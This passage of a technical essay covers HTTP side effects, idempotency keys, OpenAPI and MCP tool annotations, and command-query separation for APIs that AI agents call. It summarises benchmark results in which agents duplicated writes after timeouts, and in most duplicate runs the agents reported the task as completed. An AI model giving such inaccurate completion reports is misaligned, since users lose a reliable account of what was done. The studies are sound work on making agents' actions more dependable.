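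An address that suggests a change to data can also be harmless. Opening /delete-invoice/17 might only show a confirmation page, with a button that sends the actual deletion by POST. An automatic check of descriptions can therefore count harmless operations as violations and miss real violations that the address doesn't suggest.

The measurements above rely almost entirely on the first three kinds of check. Bogner and colleagues say they didn't run the APIs because that would have required live services, many of which need a login, and the tests could have slowed those services down. Testing for side effects is even harder, because a test can detect a deletion only by causing one. A researcher would need a copy of each service with disposable data, and the owners of public APIs seldom have a reason to provide one. A company can run these tests on copies of its own internal services, though,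 and the results would be more useful to its agents than any of the published rates.

### How people read a GET request that deletes

A wrong method can also mislead people who read the interface. Bogner, Kotstein and Pfaff tested this in an online experiment with 105 people who knew at least the basics of web APIs. Of these, 59 worked in industry, 18 were academic professionals and 28 were students. Each participant answered one multiple-choice question, with five options, about each of 12 short extracts from API descriptions. Half of the extracts followed a design rule and half broke one. The participants were split into two groups, and when one group saw the version that followed a rule, the other saw the version that broke it.

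In one pair, the operation deleted a message queue. The correct version used the DELETE method on an address ending in the queue's identifier, while the faulty version used GET on an address containing "delete-queue". When the researchers asked what the operation was for, 96% of those who saw the correct version answered correctly, compared with 38% of those who saw the faulty one. This was the largest effect of the twelve. Guessing would have produced about 20% correct answers.

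Surprisingly many people missed the purpose of an operation with "delete" in its address, perhaps because they trusted the method more than the address. The experiment can't confirm this because the two versions differed in both method and address, and either difference could have caused the confusion.

The participants also had trouble with a read declared as a write. Everyone who saw an event search sent by GET understood it, but only 60% understood the same search when it used POST and an address ending in "/events/search". Again, the two versions differed in address as well as method.

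After each question, the participants rated how hard the extract was to understand. On average, they rated the faulty deletion harder than the correct one. But among those who saw the faulty version, people who did badly did not rate it significantly harder than people who did well, so readers who got it wrong often didn't realize it. Participants with more years of practice did slightly better on the extracts that followed the rules, but not on the ones that broke them.

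The experiment tested people, and a language model might make different mistakes, but the result is still a reason not to rely on an agent's confidence when the method and the address disagree. An agent that checks addresses for words suggesting a change should look for more than obvious ones such as "delete". RESTRuler's list of such verbs originally lacked "purge", so the tool missed a violation containing that word when specialists tested it.

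### How email repaired its unsubscribe links

Some operations that used to run on GET have moved to POST because automatic programs kept triggering them. Marketing emails, for example, can carry an unsubscribe address in their header, the part of a message that mail software reads. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017), an IETF standard also known as RFC 8058, explains that anti-spam programs often fetch every address in the header to inspect it. If a GET request to the unsubscribe address ended the subscription, these programs unsubscribed people who hadn't asked to leave, and the sender couldn't tell their requests from real ones.

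Senders had worked around this by making the address open a page with a confirmation button, as Jacobs recommends for new subscribers. But the extra step annoyed people, and many reported the message as spam instead, which made it harder for the sender's mail to reach other people's inboxes. Mail programs also couldn't unsubscribe a user on request, because they would have had to interpret each company's confirmation page.

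RFC 8058 solves both problems by giving the two methods different jobs at the same address:

1. The sender puts an https address in the List-Unsubscribe header. The address identifies the recipient and the list, preferably with a code that outsiders can't forge.
2. The sender adds a second header, List-Unsubscribe-Post, with the fixed text "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click". A digital signature has to cover both headers.
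3. When the user chooses to unsubscribe, the mail program sends a POST request with that text to the address, and the sender's server removes the user without asking anything further.

A GET request to the same address can still open the confirmation page, so a scanner that fetches the address does no harm. The standard also forbids the server from redirecting the POST request, because many browsers have turned redirected POSTs into GETs, which can change the meaning of the request.

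The fix depends on scanners continuing to send only GET requests, which HTTP doesn't require. RFC 8058 forbids mail software to send the POST without the user's consent, but doesn't specify how to obtain it. If a message carries both headers, an agent that sorts someone's email can tell before sending anything that the POST will end the subscription and that it needs the user's consent. If the second header is missing, the agent can't assume that opening the link is harmless, since some senders may still unsubscribe people on a GET request.

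## Idempotence: whether a request can be repeated

An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. For example, if a mail program sends the same unsubscribe request twice, the second request does nothing because the person has already left the list. In mathematics, a function f is idempotent if f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x. Rounding to the nearest whole number is idempotent because 3.7 becomes 4, and 4 stays 4.

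To apply this to an invoicing tool, let x be the state before a call and f(x) the state after it. Archiving invoice 17 sets its status to "archived", and a second call leaves it there. If the customer's mailbox holds n emails, sending a reminder adds one, so f(n) = n + 1 and f(f(n)) = n + 2. Ten calls to an idempotent operation have the same effect as one, because the calls after the first don't change the state.

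RFC 9110 defines a web request method as idempotent if "the intended effect on the server of multiple identical requests" is the same as the effect of one. PUT, DELETE and all the safe methods are idempotent. POST and PATCH requests may or may not be. For example, a PATCH request that sets an invoice's status to "settled" can be repeated without changing the result, but one that adds ten euros to the total can't.

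As with safety, the definition covers only what the client asked for, so other side effects can add up with each repeat. Suppose the invoicing service emails the customer whenever someone replaces an invoice with PUT. Two identical requests would produce one invoice and two emails, and the service would arguably still comply, since the client asked only for the replacement. The response can also differ between repeats. For example, a second DELETE often returns a "not found" error, which an agent shouldn't mistake for a failed deletion.

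The definition also doesn't cover changes that other people make between two requests. Suppose an agent uses PUT to set an invoice to 500 euros and gets no reply. A colleague then corrects the amount to 450, and the agent repeats its request, which restores the wrong amount. If g is the colleague's change, f(g(f(x))) can differ from g(f(x)) even though f is idempotent. HTTP's remedy is the *conditional request*, in which the client names the version it last saw and the server refuses the change if the version is now different.

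### Repeatable does not mean harmless

Like a deletion, a PUT request that replaces a complete invoice with an empty one is idempotent but destructive. Adding a comment to an invoice is nearly harmless, but it isn't idempotent. If an agent adds "customer called on Tuesday" twice, the invoice has two comments, and a reader may wonder whether the customer called twice.

An agent can be freer to repeat a dangerous request than a trivial one. If a request to delete an invoice times out, the agent can usually send it again, provided the deletion was right in the first place. Before resending a request to post a comment, it should check whether the comment was posted, since a repeat could create a duplicate.

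A developer can also break idempotence by accident. HTTP defines DELETE as idempotent, but if DELETE /invoices/latest removes whichever invoice is newest, every repeat removes another one. The only sign of this is the word "latest" in the address.

### The lost reply

Suppose an agent asks the invoicing service to send a reminder and hears nothing for thirty seconds. The request may never have reached the service. The service may have sent the email, but the network lost the reply. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the email will go out later. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. If it tries again, the customer may get two reminders, and if it doesn't, the customer may get none.

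*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes this as an ambiguity in the interface, because two different histories look identical to the agent and no single next step is safe in both. A stronger model may be better at estimating which history is more likely, but its next step could still be wrong. An interface can remove the ambiguity by giving the agent more evidence, such as a way to look up the request's status. It can also make one step safe in both histories. Idempotence does this, because repeating the request is then right whatever happened to the original.

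HTTP distinguishes idempotent methods so that a client can repeat a request automatically after a lost connection. Under RFC 9110, a client should not automatically repeat a request that uses any other method unless it knows that the particular request is idempotent or can tell that the server never applied the original. Proxies, which forward requests for others, must never automatically repeat a non-idempotent request. RFC 9110 also acknowledges that some clients guess when they can repeat a request. Nottingham, one of the standard's editors, noted in an older IETF draft that some clients and intermediaries repeat requests automatically, but not consistently. An agent's request may therefore be sent twice even if the model issued it only once.

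### How an idempotency key works

An *idempotency key* is a unique label that the caller attaches to a request so that the server carries it out at most once. Payment companies widely use these keys because a duplicate payment costs someone money. Suppose the invoicing service charges customers' cards through the payment company Stripe. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and *Advanced error handling*, a charge through API v1, the older version of its interface, works as follows.

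1. Before the first attempt, the caller generates a long random string, stores it, and sends it with the POST request in a header called Idempotency-Key.
2. Stripe checks the request. Once it starts to carry the request out, it saves the result under the key, including the status code and the body of the response.
3. If the reply never arrives, the caller sends the same request with the same key. Stripe returns the saved response instead of charging the card again, and adds a header that marks the response as a replay.
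4. If the original request is still running, Stripe returns error 409. The caller should wait and then try again with the same key, since a new key could start a second charge.
5. If the key arrives with different details, such as another amount, Stripe returns an error.
6. If the caller still has no result after 24 hours, it should stop trying and find out from Stripe's records what happened. Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and would then treat a request with that key as new.

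An idempotency key prevents a second charge, but the caller may still not know whether the first one went through. A 500 error means that something went wrong on the server, possibly after the card was charged. Stripe saves this error like any other result, so a caller that repeats the request with the same key gets the same error and has to check for the charge some other way.

The rules differ between services, and even within Stripe. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, the newer interface recognises a key for 30 days and retries failed work instead of returning the old error. Synctera, which provides banking software, keeps keys for seven days and also reruns a request after a 500 error. The payment company Nuvei keeps keys for fifteen minutes. An agent that waited twenty minutes before repeating a payment with the same key would be protected at Stripe but could pay twice at Nuvei.

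There is no finished standard for idempotency keys yet. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), an IETF draft last updated in October, proposes one that would require services to publish their rules for keys, including when keys expire. PayPal currently uses a header with another name, and Square recommends putting the key in the request body. Jena and colleagues also warn that a client without prior knowledge of a server can't assume it will respect the key. Web servers commonly ignore headers they don't recognise, so a key may appear to be accepted but have no effect.

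A random idempotency key works only if the caller still has it when it retries, and an agent may lose the key in a restart. Stripe therefore also suggests deriving the key from something stable, such as a shopping cart's ID. An agent could easily reconstruct a key like "reminder-invoice-17", but that key would also block a second reminder that somebody wanted, for as long as the server stored it.

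### What agents do after a timeout

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how AI agents handle lost replies. Its test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents received ordinary office tasks, such as announcing a product release on two platforms and emailing a summary. In most runs, LIMBO caused a fault at one chosen write and compared a complete record of what the services had done with what the task required. A duplicate counted even if the agent later reversed it, because a customer who was refunded for a second charge had still been charged twice.

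The study covered nine models in 25,930 runs. Some runs used a minimal program for passing tool calls to the model, and others used one of three production harnesses, the command-line programs in which people run agents. The table shows how often the six strongest models and two weaker ones duplicated a write in the minimal program. Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the pooled figures because its runs were incomplete.

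| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out, reply lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Carried out, but reported as an error | Error 500 | 8% | 47% |
| Still in progress, carried out 90 seconds after sending | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Delivered twice by the network | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models handled lost replies so well because they checked before trying again. After a timeout, they listed recent posts or searched the Sent folder, found the original, and did not send it again. This check failed when the original request was still in progress. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post a release announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the latest posts, found no announcement, and posted it again. The original post then appeared as well, and the agent had reported the task as completed.

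In 123 runs, an agent waited at least a minute before repeating a request that was still in progress, and all 123 ended in a duplicate anyway. Nearly all of these runs involved services whose listings are slow to show new items. A sent email, for example, could take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. The agents waited that long after the timeout, but the original email wasn't sent until 90 seconds after the request, so it might not appear until three and a half minutes after the request.

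Duplicate rates here ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one run, GPT-6 Astra avoided a duplicate by asking the simulated on-call operator instead of guessing. The frontier models duplicated fewer writes when they had no means of checking (13%) than when they could check an up-to-date listing (28%). They usually asked the operator when they had nothing to check, but they trusted a listing when they had one, even when it couldn't yet show the original write.

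The 74% figure for double delivery mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes lacked protection against repetition, rather than how the models behaved. Eight of the nine models scored 74% or 75%, because the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to do anything. A different set of tools would have produced a different number.

The 0.5% was also measured under favourable conditions, because every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, the duplicate rate for faults that a check could resolve rose from 4% to 7% for the frontier models and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones. People who ask an agent to send some reminders will rarely think to add that sentence. They also may not find out about the duplicates, since in 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

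The choice of harness made almost no difference, but automatic retries did. When the surrounding software repeated failed requests without notifying the model, as many programming libraries do by default, the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Any duplicate action had already happened by the time the model saw a response.

### Why checking cannot always work

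Li proves that no amount of care would have solved the problem of requests still in progress. Suppose a write is not idempotent, accepts no idempotency key, and times out at time t₀. In world A the server never carries out the write, and in world B it does so at t₀ + δ. The service's listings lag by λ. By Proposition 1, if a strategy depends only on what the agent can observe and is certain to complete the task in world A within a time T, it is also certain to cause a duplicate in world B whenever δ is greater than T + λ.

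The proof is short:

1. In world A, only a new request can complete the task, so the agent must send one by t₀ + T.
2. Up to that moment, every listing looks the same in both worlds, because the original request has had no visible effect in either.
3. An agent that observes the same things acts in the same way, so it also sends the new request in world B.
4. The server in world B later carries out the original as well, and the write has happened twice.

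In the reminder example, suppose the agent always decides within five minutes whether to resend, but the original request sits in a queue for ten. After five minutes, the Sent folder shows no reminder in either world. The agent sends one, and in world B the customer gets a second reminder five minutes later, when the queued request goes through.

An agent can avoid this problem by giving up the certainty of finishing and reporting that it doesn't know whether the reminder went out. This is honest but leaves the work to someone else. If the agent knows the longest time Δ that a request can remain in progress, it can instead wait until after t₀ + Δ + λ, when the listing reliably shows whether the original request succeeded. But few services publish such a limit.

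Li measured how well waiting works, using software that delayed each repeated request and checked the listing before sending it. When the original request always took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When software automatically attached a key to every write, 94% of runs succeeded under the same varying delays, and the average run took a minute and a half.

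Proposition 2 explains why keys do better. Suppose the server executes the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for any repeat, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Then an agent that repeats the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgment will cause exactly one execution. The request can't execute twice, because the original, the repeats and any network copies all carry the same key, and it must execute at least once because the agent continues until the server confirms.

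Real services meet these conditions only in part. Stripe's older interface saves a 500 error and returns it on each retry, so an agent waiting for a confirmation would never get one. Its idempotency keys can also expire after a day. Within that day, the interface guarantees that a retry won't cause a second charge, but not that the charge will eventually happen. Stripe's newer interface comes closer to meeting the conditions because it tries to finish work that failed.

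### A warning compared with a key

In LIMBO's normal version, only two of the eleven non-idempotent kinds of write accepted a key. Li then ran four of the models on a version in which every write accepted one, with no other change. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For requests still in progress it fell from 61% to 9%, and for double deliveries from 74% to 7%. Nobody told the agents to use the keys, but they attached one in 98% of the runs with a fault.

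The remaining duplicates came from careless use of keys. Across these runs and a related experiment on waiting, the agents made 432 repeat requests with the original key while the first request was still in progress, and none caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those cases ended in a duplicate. Twice, an agent made up a new key for the second attempt, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the write happened twice. Software that attaches one key to each intended action and doesn't let the model change it would prevent both mistakes.

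A smaller experiment tested declarations alone. Li added a warning to each write's description that the write was not idempotent. On 216 matched runs, the duplicate rate was 24% with the warning and 22% without it. The models probably knew already that sending an email twice sends two emails, and the warning gave them no way to avoid duplicates. The sentences about how far each listing lagged behind were more useful, since agents could tell from them how long to wait before trusting a listing. When Li removed those sentences, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%.

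Wang studied the same question with AFT-Bench, a benchmark that compares pairs of runs with the same model, task, starting data and fault, but different interfaces for the agent. In one comparison, the server carried out an action but its reply was lost. One interface gave the agent only a timeout. The other identified each intended action, so that repeating it did not cause a second effect. Over 72 pairs, with models from Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI, the second interface reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.5 to 76.4).

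In another 72 pairs, something changed between the agent's plan and its action. Someone else might have updated a record, or the agent might have lost its permission. An interface that checked for such changes reduced what Wang calls unsafe commits by 50.0 points (30.6 to 68.1). Unlike duplicates, these resemble the case of the agent that overwrites a colleague's correction, which idempotence does not prevent. When Wang repeated the main safety tests on a real SQLite database, the weaker interfaces led to nine duplicates and three unsafe commits, and the richer ones led to none.

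The reduction in duplicates was smaller for the OpenAI model than for the other two, so some of what an interface provides may overlap with what a careful model already does. AFT-Bench also doesn't isolate the effect of describing an action's effects, because the richer interface both described them and enforced protection against repeats. Li's experiments separate the two better, and in them the protection accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

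The PUT method and the hint that labels an MCP tool idempotent are claims about how the server behaves, and they help only if the developer made them true. An idempotency key lets the caller mark two requests as the same action so that the server can recognise the second, though the server still has to honour the key. Developers hardly ever add support for keys, or for QUERY, by accident, so documented support with an expiry time and rules for errors is better evidence that a request can be repeated safely than a method name is. Sending a key to a server whose documentation doesn't mention keys gives very little protection, and may do harm if it makes the agent more likely to retry.

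### From simulated services to real ones

Both benchmarks cause faults on purpose, so their figures show what happens after a fault, not how often faults occur. If one write in a thousand were still in progress when the agent gave up, a duplicate rate of 56% would mean about one duplicate from this cause in 1,800 writes. If the rate of unfinished writes were one in a hundred thousand, most companies would never notice the duplicates. Neither Li nor Wang measured how often this happens, and it surely varies between a busy payment network and a small internal service.

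LIMBO's services follow the documented behaviour of real ones but are more reliable, since the operator always tells the truth when available and keys work exactly as described. The 84% for an hour's wait also depends on the range of delays Li chose, from 40 seconds to two hours. Proposition 1 doesn't depend on that range, because it holds for any service where a request can stay in progress longer than the agent will wait.

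A developer can check how a service handles idempotency keys by sending the same request twice with the same key to a test copy of the service and counting the reminders it sends. The test should cover both a second request sent while the first is still running and one sent after the first has finished, because a server may handle only one of these cases correctly.

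## What an OpenAPI description says about side effects

An agent rarely gets a test copy of a service, but it often gets an OpenAPI description, the kind of file that RESTRuler checked. The agent still has to guess a good deal about side effects, although the OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.1*, the current standard, states that the format removes guesswork in calling a service.

The invoicing service might describe its archiving operation like this:

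```yaml
/invoices/{invoiceId}/archive:
  post:
    operationId: archiveInvoice
    summary: Archive an invoice
    description: Hides the invoice from the main list. Call unarchiveInvoice to restore it.
    tags: [invoices]
    parameters:
      - {name: invoiceId, in: path, required: true, schema: {type: string}}
      - {name: notifyUrl, in: query, schema: {type: string}}
    security:
      - billingLogin: [invoices:write]
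    responses:
      '200': {description: The archived invoice}
      '409': {description: The invoice is already archived}
    callbacks:
      archived:
        '{$request.query.notifyUrl}':
          post:
            responses:
              '200': {description: Notification received}
    deprecated: false
```

| Part of the entry | Evidence about side effects |
|---|---|
| Method (post) | The operation may change something, but some searches use POST too |
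| operationId | "Archive" suggests a change that somebody can undo |
| summary | Repeats the name |
| description | Gives the effect and the way to reverse it |
| tags | None, since this tag only groups operations by subject |
| security | The caller needs permission to change invoices, so the call probably changes one |
| responses | Code 409 shows that the result depends on the invoice's status, which the call probably alters |
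| callbacks | The service may contact another address |
| deprecated | None, though callers should avoid an operation marked "true" |

An operation's description is the most informative field here, but it is optional free text. According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, ChatGPT accepts at most 300 characters for it, which leaves little room for warnings.

Some response codes give information about side effects. Under RFC 9110, code 201 means the request created a resource. Code 202 means the server has accepted the request but not finished processing it, so an agent should be wary of repeating it. Code 200 can follow a request with or without side effects.

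A callback is a request that the service may send later, here to the address the caller supplied as notifyUrl. An entry with a callback very likely has an effect outside the service. The lack of a callback is hardly evidence that there is no such effect, because the field isn't meant for describing effects like an email to the customer.

An OpenAPI operation can have twelve standard fields, but none specifies whether the operation changes anything, whether a caller can repeat it, or whether anyone can undo it. *The MCP Layer Is Being Built Outside The Contract* (Lane, 2026) gives the example of a DELETE operation that keeps the data recoverable for thirty days. The provider knows this, but OpenAPI has no field for it.

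OpenAPI has become better at describing searches. Version 3.2 added the QUERY method alongside GET and POST in September 2025, nine months before the IETF published the method, as Mitchell's *What's new in OpenAPI 3.2* shows. An author can now describe a long search as a QUERY operation. In older versions, authors can do this with an extension field, an extra field whose name starts with "x-", which the OpenAPI Initiative's *Extension Field Registry* defines.

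### When the fields disagree

Suppose the same file also contains this entry:

```yaml
/invoices/counter:
  get:
    operationId: resetCounter
    security:
      - billingLogin: [invoices:write]
    responses:
      '200': {description: OK}
```

The method suggests a read, but the name and the required permission suggest a change. If the counter supplies invoice numbers, a single call could give the next invoice a number that has already been used.

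Most entries are consistent, so a conflict means that someone made a mistake or an unusual choice. Such mistakes are more common among operations that change data. Suppose that 20 of a company's 1,000 GET operations change data. Ten of those 20 combine a name like "reset" with a write permission, because their developers got only the method wrong. Five of the 980 operations that only read data have the same combination. An agent that sees this combination should then estimate a 67% chance (10 in 15) that the operation changes data, rather than the 2% for GET operations in general.

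The example counts the name and the permission together because they may not be independent. A developer might have copied the entry for a POST operation and changed only the method and the address, and that one mistake would explain both. The name also may not describe a side effect, since a "reset counter" could count how often people have reset their passwords.

The permission is called a *scope*. Authors choose the names of scopes, and the OpenAPI specification's example distinguishes "read:pets" from "write:pets". A scope is useful evidence because somebody chose it while thinking about who should be allowed to do what, rather than how to send the request. However, some services have only one scope for everything. An agent can check for this by looking at the other GET operations in the file. If listing invoices also requires invoices:write, the scope is not evidence about resetCounter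 in particular.

Scopes can also stop a call. If the agent's developer limits its login to invoices:read, a server that enforces its scopes will refuse resetCounter, whatever the HTTP method. This won't catch every undeclared write, because the server checks the scope the API's developer assigned to the operation, not what the operation does. If the API's developer had wrongly assigned invoices:read to resetCounter, the call would go through.

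Some conflicts between fields don't matter much. In Microsoft's documentation for Copilot plugins, one sample operation has the summary "Create a new reminder" and a description about creating a budget, presumably because someone copied the text from another sample. An agent can still tell from either field that the operation creates something. But an agent that finds such a conflict in a real file should trust the rest of the file a little less, since the same person may have written all of it.

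### Description languages with a field for effects

Smithy, Amazon Web Services' language for describing interfaces, lets developers attach labels called traits to operations. Smithy's *Behavior traits* uses *readonly* for operations that are "effectively read-only" and defines *idempotent* in nearly the same words as RFC 9110. An operation can't have both traits, because *readonly* already implies *idempotent*. Client software should assume that an operation with neither trait is unsafe to retry, unless the caller supplied an idempotency key or the error response indicates that a retry is fine.

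Smithy's *HTTP bindings* specifies that the HTTP method has no influence on whether an operation counts as safe or idempotent. A developer can therefore label a search sent by POST as readonly, which no standard OpenAPI field allows. Smithy's tools also include a validator that checks whether each operation uses the most suitable method under RFC 9110, according to Smithy's *Class HttpMethodSemanticsValidator*. The validator can alert the developer to a mismatched method before anyone publishes the description, whereas an agent reading an OpenAPI file would have to notice the mismatch by itself.

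Another trait, *idempotencyToken*, marks the input that holds an idempotency key. The service must then discard repeated requests for a period that it sets, and client software may fill in the key automatically. An automatic key protects the software's own retries, but a new call by the agent would probably get a new key, so the agent should supply the key itself.

Protocol Buffers, Google's format for describing data and remote calls, has a single field called idempotency_level. Protobuf's *class IdempotencyLevel* lists three values:

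- NO_SIDE_EFFECTS, which also implies that the operation is idempotent
- IDEMPOTENT, for operations that callers can repeat but that may have side effects
- IDEMPOTENCY_UNKNOWN, which is the default

An author has no value for marking an operation as unsafe to repeat, so sending a reminder would be "unknown", as would a search that nobody had labelled.

Software can use this field to choose the HTTP method, with GET for operations without side effects and PUT for idempotent ones, instead of using POST for everything. The method is then derived from the label, so it gives an agent no additional evidence about side effects. A false label also becomes more dangerous, because caches and prefetching programs treat GET requests as safe.

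The health-data standard FHIR has a field called affectsState. FHIR's maintainers agreed in HL7's *Clarify reference to idempotent in OperationDefinition.affectsState definition* that writing an audit entry does not count as affecting state, much as writing to an access log doesn't make a GET request unsafe.

None of these fields shows whether an operation is reversible, so they wouldn't help an agent choose between archiving an invoice and deleting it. An idempotent operation can still delete data, as in Smithy's sample operation, DeleteSomething.

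### What agent platforms have added

OpenAI's GPT Actions connect custom versions of ChatGPT to outside services. The builder supplies an OpenAPI description and can add OpenAI's extension field, x-openai-isConsequential, to any operation. If the field is true, ChatGPT must ask the user before every call. If it is false, the user also gets an "always allow" button. If the builder leaves it out, ChatGPT assumes false for GET operations and true for all others. Because resetCounter is a GET operation, a user could by default approve it permanently the first time ChatGPT asks to call it.

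OpenAI's documentation still gives these rules, but they won't matter for much longer. According to *Configuring actions in GPTs*, the company is retiring custom GPTs on all plans. Affected Enterprise workspaces will lose theirs on 11 December 2026, or on 11 February 2027 if they have an approved deferral or belong to the US government's FedRAMP programme. Custom actions do not move automatically to the plugins that replace them.

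Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the same field with the same defaults. Microsoft advises developers to set it to true for any action with side effects in the external system, but the first example in the same documentation sets it to false for an operation that creates a reminder, so that the user gets the "always allow" button. An agent that took "false" to mean "no side effects" would be wrong about Microsoft's own example. The field controls a confirmation prompt, and a developer may set it to false just to avoid annoying prompts.

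Developers can also fill in the field without considering each operation. LornaJane's *Add OpenAI flags to OpenAPI descriptions* gives a recipe that marks every POST operation as consequential. OpenAI's defaults already treat POST operations that way, so the recipe changes nothing, and the flags give an agent no information beyond the HTTP method.

GitHub has a more specific extension, triggersNotification, which marks an operation that notifies other people. GitHub added it so that client software would wait three seconds between such requests instead of one, but an agent could also use it to identify these operations.

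Such extensions are rare in published files. Lane searched 17,615 OpenAPI documents from 7,213 providers for extensions that help turn an interface into tools for agents, and found them at ten providers, or 0.14%. Those providers used thirteen different field names, four of which meant "make this operation a tool". OpenAI's field isn't among the thirteen, so either no provider had published it or Lane didn't count it as this kind of extension.

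The count probably understates how many companies have considered side effects, because some add these fields only while generating a tool and then discard the modified description, so the fields never appear in the published file. Lane also reports that someone has proposed standard fields for an operation's intent and effects, and that OpenAPI's maintainers wanted people to try them as an extension first.

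### How converters pass errors on

Many agents never see the OpenAPI file, because developers often use a converter to turn it into a set of MCP tools. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) cites a study by Mastouri and colleagues in which 88.6% of 116 official MCP servers relied wholly or partly on ordinary web interfaces. *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026) points out that anything missing from the description will also be missing from the generated tool.

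MCP has hints for whether a tool is read-only, destructive or idempotent. OpenAPI has no equivalent fields, so converters derive the hints from the HTTP method. *Add support for standard MCP tool annotations*, a plan for the rmcp-openapi converter, gives the full mapping, and the converter's documentation lists automatic hints of this kind among its released features. The table applies the mapping to some possible operations of the invoicing service.

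| Operation | Hints derived from the method | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| GET /invoices/counter (resetCounter) | Read-only, idempotent | Resets the invoice numbers |
| POST /invoices/search | Not read-only, not idempotent | None |
| POST /invoices/17/purge | Not read-only, but not destructive | Removes the invoice for good |
| PATCH /invoices/17, setting the status to "archived" | Destructive, not idempotent | Reversible, and a repeat does nothing more |
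| DELETE /invoices/17, with a thirty-day bin | Destructive, idempotent | Reversible for thirty days |

Marking the purge as non-destructive is perhaps the worst of these errors. The plan marks every POST operation this way on the grounds that POST creates new things and leaves existing data alone, which is often but not always true. The plan also gives no hints for methods it doesn't list, including QUERY, which was designed for safe searches.

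Conversion also makes the error in resetCounter harder to spot. The OpenAPI entry contained a GET method and a write scope that conflicted with it. The plan's code sets the hints from the method alone and leaves the scope out of the tool it passes on. The agent would probably still see the name, but next to an explicit read-only label. That label looks like somebody's judgment about this particular operation, but the code derived it only from the method.

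Converters also disagree. *Transform OpenAPI Specs into AI-Friendly Tools* describes one that treats PUT, POST and DELETE as dangerous and asks for confirmation. It would ask before the purge, but also before every search sent by POST. Its list doesn't mention PATCH, and neither converter would stop resetCounter.

A converter can also discard a correct declaration. *LAPIS* (García García, 2026) describes a compact format that reduces the length of OpenAPI files by 85.5% on average, measured in tokens. One of its rules removes all extensions, on the view that they provide no value for a model's reasoning. If a developer had marked resetCounter as consequential, the converted file would omit that marking.

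Dunkel calls it unsound to infer an operation's effects from the HTTP method alone, citing POST /search and GET /admin/reset-cache as counterexamples. In the DADL format, authors can instead label each tool as read, write, admin or dangerous, the last for destructive or irreversible operations. If the label is missing, the software does not infer one. The company StackOne made a similar change in July 2026. Its *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) explains that each action is now labeled as a read, write, delete, search or execute action, and that software derives the MCP hints from this label.

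A DADL label is a better source than the HTTP method if whoever wrote it knows what the operation does. But Dunkel designed DADL so that a language model could write a file from a service's documentation in one pass. A label produced that way is a model's interpretation of documentation the agent could have read itself, so it can't reveal an effect that the documentation omits.

### Descriptions compared with running services

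Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often OpenAPI descriptions match the side effects of the services they describe. RESTRuler, for example, did not measure this, because it never called the services.

The nearest figure measures whether calls work, not their side effects. Mastouri and colleagues built AutoMCP, a program that generates MCP servers from OpenAPI descriptions. Dunkel reports that its success rate was 76% at first and 94.2% after automated repairs. Some of the failures may have come from descriptions that didn't match the service, and others from the conversion.

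Descriptions are probably less accurate about side effects than about the details that make a call succeed. A wrong address or login method makes calls fail, which gives someone a reason to correct the file, but calls still succeed if the description doesn't mention that the service emails the customer. Gaikwad's sample tool for creating a task is described as "Create a task in a project." According to the accompanying text, a full description should also mention that the operation notifies the assignee, but an agent with only the short version would have no reason to expect that.

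## Command-query separation in program code and query languages

When a description omits an effect, an agent has little to go on except the operation's name and what it returns. These would often be enough under *command-query separation*, a design rule that Meyer (1997) argues for in *Object-Oriented Software Construction*. Under this rule, every operation is either a *query*, which returns information and changes nothing, or a *command*, which changes something and returns nothing. If the invoicing service followed the rule strictly, an agent could safely call any operation that returned a result.

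Meyer sums the rule up as "asking a question should not change the answer". He argues that following it lets people reason about a program as they do about mathematics, where n + n always equals 2 × n. This equality can fail if n is a function that adds one to a stored counter and returns the new value, because a reader can no longer replace a call with its value. If the counter starts at zero, 2 × n calls the function once and gives 2, but n + n calls it twice and gives 1 + 2 = 3.

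Fowler (2005), in *Command Query Separation*, gives the more practical reason that programmers can add queries anywhere and reorder them with much more confidence. An agent benefits in the same way, since it can read twenty invoices in any order, or read one twice, before deciding what to change.

### Changes that callers can't observe

A query may still change something internally. Suppose the invoicing program calculates a customer's balance the first time someone asks for it and caches the result. This changes the data in memory, but every question about the customer still gets the same answer. Meyer calls this a change of *concrete state*, meaning the data as the program stores it. The rule only forbids queries from changing the *abstract state*, which is what callers can find out.

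More formally, let a(c) be the abstract state that the stored data c represents. A query may replace c₁ with c₂ as long as a(c₁) = a(c₂). Meyer's example is an object for complex numbers that can store a number in two coordinate systems. It converts from one to the other only when a caller asks for a coordinate it doesn't yet have. In another example, a function finds the largest item in a list by moving a cursor through it, then puts the cursor back where it was.

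A tool that detects concrete changes is easy to write, but it would also reject the cache, the conversion and the cursor. A compiler can't generally tell whether several changes cancel out. Meyer therefore calls the rule "a methodological precept, not a language constraint", which leaves developers to follow it by convention.

Whether a change is abstract also depends on which queries are available to callers. Suppose the invoicing service logs every access. Listing invoices counts as a query as long as no operation shows the log. If a developer later adds an operation that returns the log, listing invoices breaks the rule, even though its code hasn't changed. HTTP avoids this problem by defining safety by what the client requests.

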